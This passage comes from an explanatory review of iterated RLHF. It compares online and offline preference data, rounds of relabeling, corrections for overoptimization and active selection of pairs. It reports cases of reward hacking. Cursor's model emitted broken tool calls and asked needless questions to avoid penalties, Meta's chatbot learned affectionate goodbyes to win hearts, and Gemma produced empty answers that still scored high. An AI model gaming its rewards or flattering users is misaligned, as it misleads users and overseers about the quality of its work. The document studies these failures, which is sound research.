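A comparison seems to be most useful when the policy is still likely to give the answers in it. To test whether online training did better only because it saw a wider range of answers, researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. On three of the four datasets, the offline results hardly improved. When they shuffled the pairs only slightly, performance held up. On the fourth dataset, from Chat Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the shuffled pairs came much closer to online performance. With a different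 loss, which trains the model only to imitate the better answer in each pair, the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training, so the importance of order depends partly on the training method.

Offline training barely improved on the starting model when both answers in each pair came from the final, much stronger online policy. It worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A developer who buys labels on a stronger model's answers may therefore gain less than the quality of those answers suggests.

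Fresh answers also help more when the best answers are unlikely under the reference policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. When the best answers were very short, and so unlikely under the reference policy, drawing new answers more frequently sped up learning and raised the true reward. When the best answers were of average length, it made almost no difference. In the terms of Kim and colleagues' theory, coverage was already good in the second case.

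A more recent study suggests that the answers needn't come from the very latest version of the model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often the model generated new answers. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline training, 81.6% with new answers every ten updates, and 83.1% with new answers at every update. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rates were lower, but the gap between offline and online training was similar.

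They found the same on math problems, where a program checked the final answers and there was no learned reward model to exploit. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 53.7% with offline training, 58.9% with new answers every hundred updates, and 58.7% with new answers at every update. Part of the advantage of online training therefore does not come from correcting the reward model. The results also suggest that a developer can wait for a batch of labels without losing most of the benefit, though the gaps between batches of human labels would probably be much longer than a hundred updates.

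*LIONs* (2024) started with a model trained with DPO on 10,000 existing pairs. Training it on another 10,000 samples of its own, labeled by a reward model, brought it to about the level of a model trained on 100,000 existing pairs, so the new comparisons helped about as much as 90,000 more existing pairs would have. The paper cautions that a different reward model might change the result.

### When older or mixed data does as well

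A weak model may learn little from its own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with DPO, either on answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset or on the model's own answers. The same preference model labeled both sets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

| Model | Before training | Existing answers | Own answers |
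|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, gained three times as much from its own answers as from existing ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from existing ones, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own. Over two rounds, Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on existing answers first and its own second, compared with 23.8% when it trained on existing answers both times. Llama-3 did best with its own answers in both rounds.

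Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and its own answers may be too similar to provide them. Once it can produce good answers, it learns more from comparisons among them. A developer with a weak starting model may therefore do better to use existing data first and save its labeling budget for the improved model.

Offline training can be harder to stop at the right time, even when it reaches the same peak as online training. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared the two on answers to people seeking counseling. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better with online data throughout. For an 8-billion-parameter model, online training only matched the best offline checkpoints. Performance rose and then fell in both offline runs but was steadier in the online runs.

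Fresh answers can also make things worse if the labeler is unreliable. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used the same external reward model for offline and online DPO. The offline version improved by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held that gain, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied much more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps producing answers that exploit the reward model's biases, and the reward model keeps scoring them highly. In the example of the invented sources, the old reward model would have given the policy's new answers the same mistaken score of 3.

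## Collecting and retraining in rounds

Iterated RLHF can break this loop if people judge the policy's new answers. The developers who have described their methods collect labels and retrain in rounds, because labels arrive in batches. They also have to decide which old labels to keep and which version of the policy to start each round from, since a poor starting point can waste the new labels.

### What developers have disclosed

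At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The first 44,000 comparisons used replies from a model not yet trained with RLHF. The next 52,000 used replies selected by best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. The last 22,000 used replies from RLHF-trained models, which the team updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

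The weekly updates were meant to add labels for high-scoring answers, of which the reward model had seen few and on which it was less reliable. Each week the researchers mixed the new labels with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so they also kept several versions of the policy in use at once.

Bai and colleagues relied very little on the KL penalty and thought it might be unnecessary. They set its coefficient λ to 0.001, and KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to only 52.5%.

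To check whether the improvement came only from having more labels, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset covered only the original model's replies, and the other contained about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is some of the best evidence from human labels that newer answers are worth labeling. But only a third of the mixture came from RLHF models, so part of the benefit may come from labeling the best of 16 replies. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and their work probably improved, which would favor the later labels.

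The final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' preferences in 74% of comparisons from the first phase, but only 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Even with weekly updates, its scores did not match how much crowdworkers preferred the trained models.

The data also contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request, and further rounds of the same kind would have had the same gap. When crowdworkers tested the model with harmful requests, they chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. The reward model therefore learned mostly what to avoid. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team trained on a larger share of ordinary requests and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply in future.

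Bai and colleagues also tested a way to detect overoptimization without new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores for the policy agreed until it had trained on about 150,000 samples, then diverged. A developer could treat such a divergence as a sign that a new round is due, though the test misses any error that both reward models share.

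Meta collected labels on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open models. It gathered 1,418,091 comparisons of helpfulness and safety in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Meta collected labels on the latest model before training the next one because, it said, a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy's answers change. The reward model was still improving with more data when collection ended.

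Meta also found that training only on recent answers can make a model lose skills. Up to the third version, it trained each model only on the highest-scoring answers from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It says this improved performance considerably but gives no figures.

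*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of collecting preferences and retraining. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels it had collected, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches, because their answers were closer to those of the model being trained. Meta discarded pairs in which the labeler had only a slight preference, and wrote harder prompts as the model improved. General English made up 82% of the comparisons and coding 7%, but the paper does not give the total number of comparisons.

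The Llama papers describe how Meta scheduled its collection, but neither gives the cost of a round or compares a new round with skipping it or with limiting optimization against the old reward model more tightly. They therefore don't show whether the money would have been better spent another way.

### Feedback from product users

Users of a product can supply feedback continuously. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot on the heart emojis that users can attach to its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. If the team used each heart only once, collecting those 100,000 hearts took about 100 million replies.

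Users give a heart to a single answer without comparing it with another, so a heart is not a preference label. Still, the reward model predicted users' behavior well at first. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts.

The team then trained three versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and 0.3 raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on safety than the one without the heart reward, and helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly. With too much optimization, it began to end replies with phrases such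 as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which may be why saying goodbye earned a high score.

New data might not correct this habit. If users do respond to affectionate goodbyes with hearts, a reward model retrained on the following week's reactions will still score those goodbyes highly. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

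Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described a much shorter cycle. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns them into rewards, and can release an updated model every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, which dates the announcement to March 2026, the rewards reflect signals such as whether a user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor also tests each update for regressions before release.

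A summary on daily.dev reports that, with this training, Composer 1.5's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. It also reports that the model exploited the rewards by producing broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits. Using data only hours old did not prevent either problem, because both came from how Cursor turned users' behavior into rewards.

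### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf and colleagues tested the main choices in iterated RLHF separately. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

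In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, turning negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. When the policy was restarted from the reference each round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

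Of three ways to use the labels, pooling those from every round gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the newest 1,000 labels did only slightly worse than training on 1,000 sampled from all the rounds.

A reward model trained on the newest 1,000 labels, from the fourth round, avoided the collapse that occurred with 1,000 labels from the first. Since the number of labels was the same, this supports the view that it matters which answers people label, as well as how many.

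Pooling may have an advantage simply because it provides more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 labels, while the others still had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely improved on guessing below about 2,000 comparisons, so the extra labels could have made an unusually large difference. Pooling may help less when each round brings tens of thousands of labels. None of the configurations used 4,000 labels on the original model's answers, so the study can't separate the effect of fresh labels from that of a larger pool.

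The study also doesn't test whether new labels are better than stronger regularization. Wolf and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so even at 200 nats the KL penalty subtracted only 0.02 from the reward. A developer could have avoided the negative scores in the first round by stopping earlier. The study does show that policies could train for longer without such a collapse once the reward model had learned from newer answers.

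Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the smaller reward models, none of these did as well as pooling the labels. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close by the fourth round. Pooling makes each new reward model slower to train, but it avoids having to run an ensemble.

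### Where to start each round

The developer can start each round from the original reference policy or continue training the latest one. Wolf and colleagues tested both, along with a compromise that starts from parameters partway between the previous round's initial and final policies.

Restarting from the reference was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies improved every round with labels sampled in the same way. The compromise also improved steadily, but it did not catch up with restarting and could not correct the most overoptimized runs.

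Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. The example of the invented sources helps explain why this is hard to reverse. Suppose an overoptimized policy invents sources in all but one of every 10,000 answers. If the developer collects 1,000 pairs of its answers, there is only an 18% chance that at least one of the 2,000 answers has no invented sources. Labelers would almost always be comparing two answers with invented sources, so their choices would not teach the reward model to prefer real sources.

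Even a perfect reward model would not quickly repair this policy, because the policy almost never gives a good answer that training could reinforce. The original reference policy cites one real source in about 40% of its answers. If training restarts from that policy, a corrected reward model can favor those answers immediately.

The example also suggests a reason to compare answers from different versions of a model. If one answer in a pair came from an older version, labelers could compare invented sources with a real one. Meta compared answers across versions for both Llama models to make the data more varied.

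Anthropic likewise trained a new policy in each round. The drawback is that the developer has to repeat the policy training each time, and the policy can't build on improvements from the previous round.

### How retraining can reinforce an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated retraining can itself lead a policy astray. The policy writes the answers on which the next reward model trains, so a change in the policy also changes its future scores. Standard training ignores this effect and treats the current reward model as fixed. To take it into account, the policy would have to maximize

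r(y) + g·I(y)

Here r(y) is the current score of answer y, and I(y) is its influence, or how the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the direction in which those parameters would move to raise the average score of the policy's answers. The product g·I(y), called the steering term, is positive if retraining on y would raise that average and negative if it would lower it.

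Accurate labels can prevent retraining from giving the policy an incentive to manipulate the reward model. Suppose labelers rate single answers correctly, and the developer fits the reward model by least squares with a constant term. The reward model's errors on its training data then average zero. The policy's average score after retraining equals the true average quality of its answers, so the policy can raise that score only by improving its answers on average.

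The score before retraining has no such guarantee. Suppose a reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its number of sources by some weight. An answer with two sources has a true quality of 2, and each additional source reduces that by 0.5. In each round, labelers rate the policy's current answers correctly, the developer fits the weight to those ratings, and the policy adds one source if that would raise its score.

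| Round | Sources now | True quality now | Fitted weight | Score for one more source | True quality with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The reward model scores the current answers without error in every round, but quality still falls from 2 to 0. Pooling the ratings from all four rounds would not help, because the best-fitting weight would still be positive, at about 0.28. A policy that took retraining into account would stay at two sources, because a third source would earn 1.5 after retraining instead of the 3 that the current reward model predicts.

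The reward model fails here because it is too simple to represent quality that falls as sources are added. Comparisons would fix this case, since labelers would choose two sources over three and the weight would become negative. Gauthier and colleagues show that the steering term also exists when the labels are comparisons, but they use ratings in their simulation with a known true quality.

In that simulation, an answer was a point with ten coordinates, and quality was highest at one target point. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the latest 50 answers, with five new answers added each round. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy moved toward the target and then drifted away, while a policy trained with the correction reached it. This drift was especially likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent true quality. A larger reward model could substantially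 improve the standard method.

Calculating the exact steering term is impractical for a large reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues' method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), estimates how retraining on an answer would change that answer's own score. FPO lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. It compares the two most recent reward models to estimate which answers are overrated without asking a labeler. For example, if retraining has just reduced an answer's score from 3 to 2, the simplest form of FPO treats the answer as still overrated and lowers its score further.

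One experiment ran FPO on Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight candidate answers and was trained on the one with the highest adjusted score, while another Llama-3.2-1B model supplied the preference labels. A third model judged answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The practical version of FPO beat standard iterated RLHF on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties. A version that used the labeler's true preferences to calculate the correction had a win rate of 63.2%.

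The higher figure overstates what a developer could expect, because that version of FPO consulted the labeler to choose among candidates and the standard method did not. The 54.6% figure has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the advantage may be very small. Both figures compare FPO with the standard method, so they don't show whether standard retraining made the model worse than it was at the start.

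Wolf and colleagues report more favorable results, but under different conditions. In their most successful setup, they kept all the labels and restarted the policy in each round, while Gauthier and colleagues continued training the same policy for hundreds or thousands of rounds. In the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited what it could learn from new labels. Wolf and colleagues also got poor results when they continued from the latest policy. Larger reward models helped in both studies. If quality keeps falling despite accurate labels on new answers, a developer should therefore try a larger reward model, or retrain more of the existing one, before buying another batch of labels.

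### Reweighting old labels

A reward model with limited capacity can't be accurate on every possible answer. Ackermann and colleagues point out that even with unlimited labels on the reference policy's answers, it may fit those answers at the expense of the ones the policy gives now. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, retrains the reward model on the old labels but gives each pair of answers the weight

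π(y)·π(y′) / (π_ref(y)·π_ref(y′))

If the current policy is twice as likely as the reference to give each answer in a pair, the pair counts four times as much, and if it is half as likely to give each, the pair counts a quarter as much. The labeler's choice does not affect the weight, because the method assumes people would judge the same two texts the same way whichever policy wrote them.

After the reward model is retrained, the new method continues training the policy and measures KL from the policy at the start of the new stage. The experiments used Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy and about 278,000 labels from a gold model. Standard RLHF won 62.9% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries, averaged over three runs. The new method won 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three, without any new labels. Three stages took about a fifth more computing time than standard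 training. In a single longer run, the fifth stage added only half a percentage point.

However, the weights probably explain little of this improvement. Exact weights can become extremely uneven for long answers. If the policy has made every token in a 50-token summary 10% more likely, the whole summary is 117 times as likely, and a pair of such summaries has a weight of nearly 14,000. A few pairs could then determine the entire reward model.

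To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues used a version of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001, so no pair could have a weight above 1.0023. A pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would still keep about 90% of its weight. The retrained reward model therefore learned from almost the same data as before.

Another test suggests that most of the gain came from measuring KL from a more recent policy. In single runs, standard RLHF had a win rate of 59.6%. Making this change while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. As with REBEL, moving the reference point weakens regularization. Lowering λ also improved standard RLHF, but not as much as the full method. The published tests do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they can't isolate the effect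 of the weighting.

The team did use exact weights in a small two-dimensional simulation, where the method came close to the best policy after three stages while standard training stalled. Exact weighting may therefore work when the old and new answers overlap enough. But it requires the original policy's probability for each labeled answer, which is often unavailable for public data. It also can't help when the old labels include no answers like the ones the policy now gives, which is probably the case in the example of the invented sources.

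Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy at every stage and kept improving, while Wolf and colleagues found that continued policies failed to recover. The difference may come from regularization within each round. Ackermann and colleagues used a λ of 0.05 for the continued policy, compared with 0.0001 in the other study, although the two reward scales may not be comparable. If the stronger penalty kept the policy from badly overoptimizing, the next stage started from a sound model. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for developers who don't restart from the reference policy. A developer who wants to carry improvements from one round to the next may therefore need to regularize harder within each round while still collecting new labels.

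## Choosing which comparisons to label

Whatever policy a developer starts a round from, it must still choose which pairs of answers to label. Many pairs would barely improve the reward model. In the invented-sources example, the reference policy invents sources in one answer out of a thousand, so a developer who labels random pairs needs about 2,500 to get five that involve invented sources.

Active selection helps when generating an answer costs much less than having a person judge it. For each prompt, the developer samples several answers, say 16, which form 120 pairs. Several reward models predict which answer in each pair a labeler would prefer. The developer sends a labeler only the pair on which those predictions differ most, updates the reward models with the result, and repeats the process with new prompts.

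For about 1.6% of prompts, at least one of the 16 answers contains invented sources. If the reward models always disagree most about those answers, the developer will get the five comparisons from about 315 labels. This requires generating about 5,000 answers, as many as with random pairs, but buying only an eighth of the labels.

The saving disappears if the reward models share a mistake. If all of them have learned that more sources are better, they will all score the response with invented sources clearly higher, and the pair will never reach a labeler. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles often share errors of this kind far from their training data, which limits active selection as much as pessimistic scoring.

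### Missing data and divided labelers

A prediction near 50% can mean that the reward model has had too little training on similar pairs, or that people are split. Suppose five reward models compare an answer citing a real source with one that invents sources. They predict a 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90% chance that a labeler prefers the answer with the real source. For the two summaries of the wedding post, which divided seven labelers four to three, the same models predict 55%, 56%, 57%, 58% and 59%.

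If p is the average prediction and pᵢ is the prediction of model i, the variance of the next label has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For the sources, this is 0.24 = 0.04 + 0.20. For the wedding post, it is 0.2451 = 0.0002 + 0.2449. The first term, the variance of the predictions, reflects missing data, and more labels can reduce it. The second term reflects disagreement among labelers and remains however many labels the developer buys. A developer who picks the pair with an average prediction closest to 50% would buy an eighth label for the wedding post.

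Researchers call uncertainty from missing data epistemic and uncertainty from divided annotators aleatoric. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from disagreement among annotators. Measuring aleatoric uncertainty directly requires several labels on the same item, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public preference datasets that have them.

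The estimate of missing data depends on the quality of the ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty and found that the size of the underlying model and its starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models, and many would probably have done better with a model already trained to score answers.

### The test at Google DeepMind

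The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 varied prompts. The labels came from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It sampled each choice from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are.

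The reward model has 100 small scoring heads added to measure uncertainty. Each head sums the outputs of two networks, one trained on the labels and one fixed at its random starting weights. The fixed networks are meant to keep the heads' scores different where there are few labels. All the heads share one language model, so together they add less than 5% to its parameters.

For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and the simulated labeler compared the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the heads. One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.". The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and only a comparison of that pair could provide the reward model with information about the right answer.

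Asghari and colleagues compared four methods.

| Method | Who writes the labeled answers | When training uses new labels | Which pair goes to the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest trained model | Every 25,600 labels, training again from the start | Random |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 answers |
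| Information-directed | Current model | Every 64 labels | Most uncertain pair from 16 answers |

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and active selection. Asghari and colleagues found a large improvement from offline to online training, which continually updates the model on its own answers, and another from online training to the information-directed method, which also chooses the pairs to label. However, they quantify the label saving only for the two changes together. The information-directed method's extra heads had more layers than the scoring head in the other methods, but giving those methods a similar head did not improve them.

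The offline method already included a form of early stopping. The team saved its policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the best win rate on separate test prompts, so the policy used in the comparison had not trained past its peak. The team did not test a pessimistic offline method, even though the same 100 heads could have supplied low reward estimates.

A ratio of label counts can also make a moderate improvement look dramatic, because quality rises slowly with more labels. In the earlier √(ln M) illustration, a 10% larger gain took about 69,000 labels instead of 10,000, so a method that achieved it with 10,000 would be credited with a nearly sevenfold reduction in labels.

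### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels under their method would match a billion offline labels. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the policy ties with the starting model, and b sets how fast its share of losses shrinks after that. Multiplying n by ten divides the share of losses by 10^b.

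Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels needed to match n actively selected ones. The ratio of offline to actively selected labels grows as n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the information-directed method and b₀ to the offline one. A ratio of 10 at 20,000 actively selected labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b₁ is a little more than twice b₀.

Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. It requires the offline curve to keep its shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If offline training levels off below that, it may never match the other win rate, however many labels it uses, and the ratio would then be meaningless.

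Human labelers would also make the method much slower. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. The simulator labels each batch immediately, but people labeling one batch a day would need most of a year. Larger batches would shorten this, but the reward model would choose many pairs before learning from any of them, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving would remain.

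### The nudge that prevented collapse

Online training worked for a while and then collapsed, as earlier online methods had. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the signal that trains the policy. When the reward model compares answer y with answer y′, the signal for y is

P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε

The number ε is the small positive nudge added to each signal. A positive signal makes the policy more likely to give a response, and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair counts once in each order, so both responses get a signal. If the reward model gives y a 70% chance of beating y′, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for y and −0.2 for y′. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

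Asghari and colleagues do not give the value of the nudge, ε, or explain why it works. It may work by limiting the shift of probability to unjudged text, which also occurs in DPO. Overall, training with the nudge raises the probability of answers the model already gives more than it lowers it.

The team also tried two ordinary forms of restraint. It went back to a policy from before the collapse, and it tried a lower learning rate, which delayed the collapse. Both gave lower win rates than the nudge. The method also has a KL penalty, but the penalty measures drift from a running average of the policy's recent parameters, so it limits how fast the policy changes without tying it to the original model.

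### Random pairs as a rival

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing which pairs to label still helps once the answers come from the current model. They trained four models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and UltraFeedback. Instead of human judges, they used three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork and the safety model Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5.

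The selection rule has two steps. The first keeps the prompts on which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, estimated by averaging −ln π(y) over several answers. The second selects for labeling the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, λ·ln(policy/reference).

The table gives some of the results, averaged over three runs. Each judge supplied the labels and measured the trained model's win rate against the same model before preference training. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

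| Dataset, model and judge | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, chosen pairs | Benchmarks, random pairs | Benchmarks, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
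| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Choosing pairs gave a higher average win rate than using random pairs in six of the 12 harmlessness settings and three of the nine UltraFeedback settings. When GPT-5 models judged these two datasets, random pairs did better in all six settings. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and they show no consistent benefit from selection.

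Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with nine for random pairs. The extra three minutes matter a lot when a reward model labels instantly, but they could be minor when people take hours to label a batch.

The clearest benefit was for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where some runs with random pairs lost much of their general ability while runs with chosen pairs did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may make fragile models more stable, but the evidence is thin. The random-pair runs lost an average of 9.55 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what three runs would give if one collapsed and two did not. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost about as much with chosen pairs as with random ones. For Llama-3.2-3B on that dataset, the better method depended on the judge. With Skywork,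 the model lost an average of 10.4 points with random pairs and 0.7 with chosen ones, but with DeBERTa it lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and none with random ones.

### Higher win rates from worse models

Win rates often rose while the model's general ability fell. With DeBERTa as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of harmlessness comparisons after training on random pairs, but lost 5.3 points on the benchmarks. After training on chosen pairs, it won 96.7% and lost 2.1 points.

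In one run, Gemma-2B's answers averaged 206 characters before training against the Beaver reward model, 59 after 200 steps and four after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, while the win rate had passed 70%. In another run, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election had not been rigged.

Labels on the current model's outputs did not prevent these failures, because the judge preferred the bad answers. Choosing different pairs to label can't fix that, since the same judge labels them. A developer who uses a model to judge the answers therefore needs a separate test of ability.

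### Why the two results differ

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared two kinds of online training. Even their random pairs came from the current model, and Asghari and colleagues also found that labeling the current model's answers works much better than labeling the starting model's. The results differ on how much selecting pairs adds to that.

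Oh and colleagues think that modern models learn so much in pretraining that even random samples of their answers are informative enough. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because selection still helped with Google DeepMind's Gemma model, which also had extensive pretraining and wrote its own answers.

Asghari and colleagues looked for disagreement among 100 heads. The second step of the other rule favors pairs with a large implicit-reward gap, which measures how much training has already changed the relative probability of the two answers rather than uncertainty. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the gap is zero for every pair and this step can't distinguish between them.

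The name "active preference learning" is ambiguous. Oh and colleagues take it from Muldrew and colleagues (2024), but according to *CoAct* (2026), the preference step in Muldrew's work picks the pairs on which the model is least certain, which is nearly the reverse of Oh's rule. The entropy step may also narrow the data, because its estimate adds up over all the words of an answer and so favors prompts that lead to long answers. Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, labeled one pair for every prompt.

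A separate reward model may also matter. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy online without one, the results were somewhat better than with offline training but much worse than with their main online method. This is evidence that a reward model helps online training, but they did not test whether it also makes selecting comparisons more useful.

The experiments also differed in scale. Selection may help only if the prompts are more varied or there are more labels than in the 10,000 examples Oh and colleagues used, but neither team tested this. Oh and colleagues say it is also unclear whether their result would hold for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

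Both teams used simulated labelers. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, random pairs also did well when GPT-5 was the judge, so a poor judge can't explain the lack of benefit they found. But Asghari and colleagues measured success only by win rate, as judged by the same simulator that supplied the labels, and reported no benchmark results. Their gains could hide some of the losses that Oh and colleagues found.

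Telling these explanations apart would require running both selection rules on the same model with the same prompts and judge, which neither team did. A third study compared several rules under equal conditions, but with answers from other models.

### Uncertain pairs and pairs with a wide gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, to answer about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 heads on an existing reward model estimated each answer's score and uncertainty. For each prompt, a selection rule then chose two answers, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model judged which was better. The team used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

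Suppose the ensemble scores answer A at 3 ± 0.5, B at 2 ± 2, and C at 0 ± 0.5. The InfoMax rule picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is A and B, because B could be much better or much worse than A. The DeltaUCB rule picks the pair that could have the widest gap. B could score as high as 4 and C as low as −0.5, so it picks B and C.

The study's other new rule, DRTS, draws a random score for every answer from its plausible range and picks the highest-scoring answer. It then draws new scores and picks the lowest-scoring answer. An older rule, double Thompson sampling, picks the highest-scoring answer both times, so it tends to compare two strong answers.

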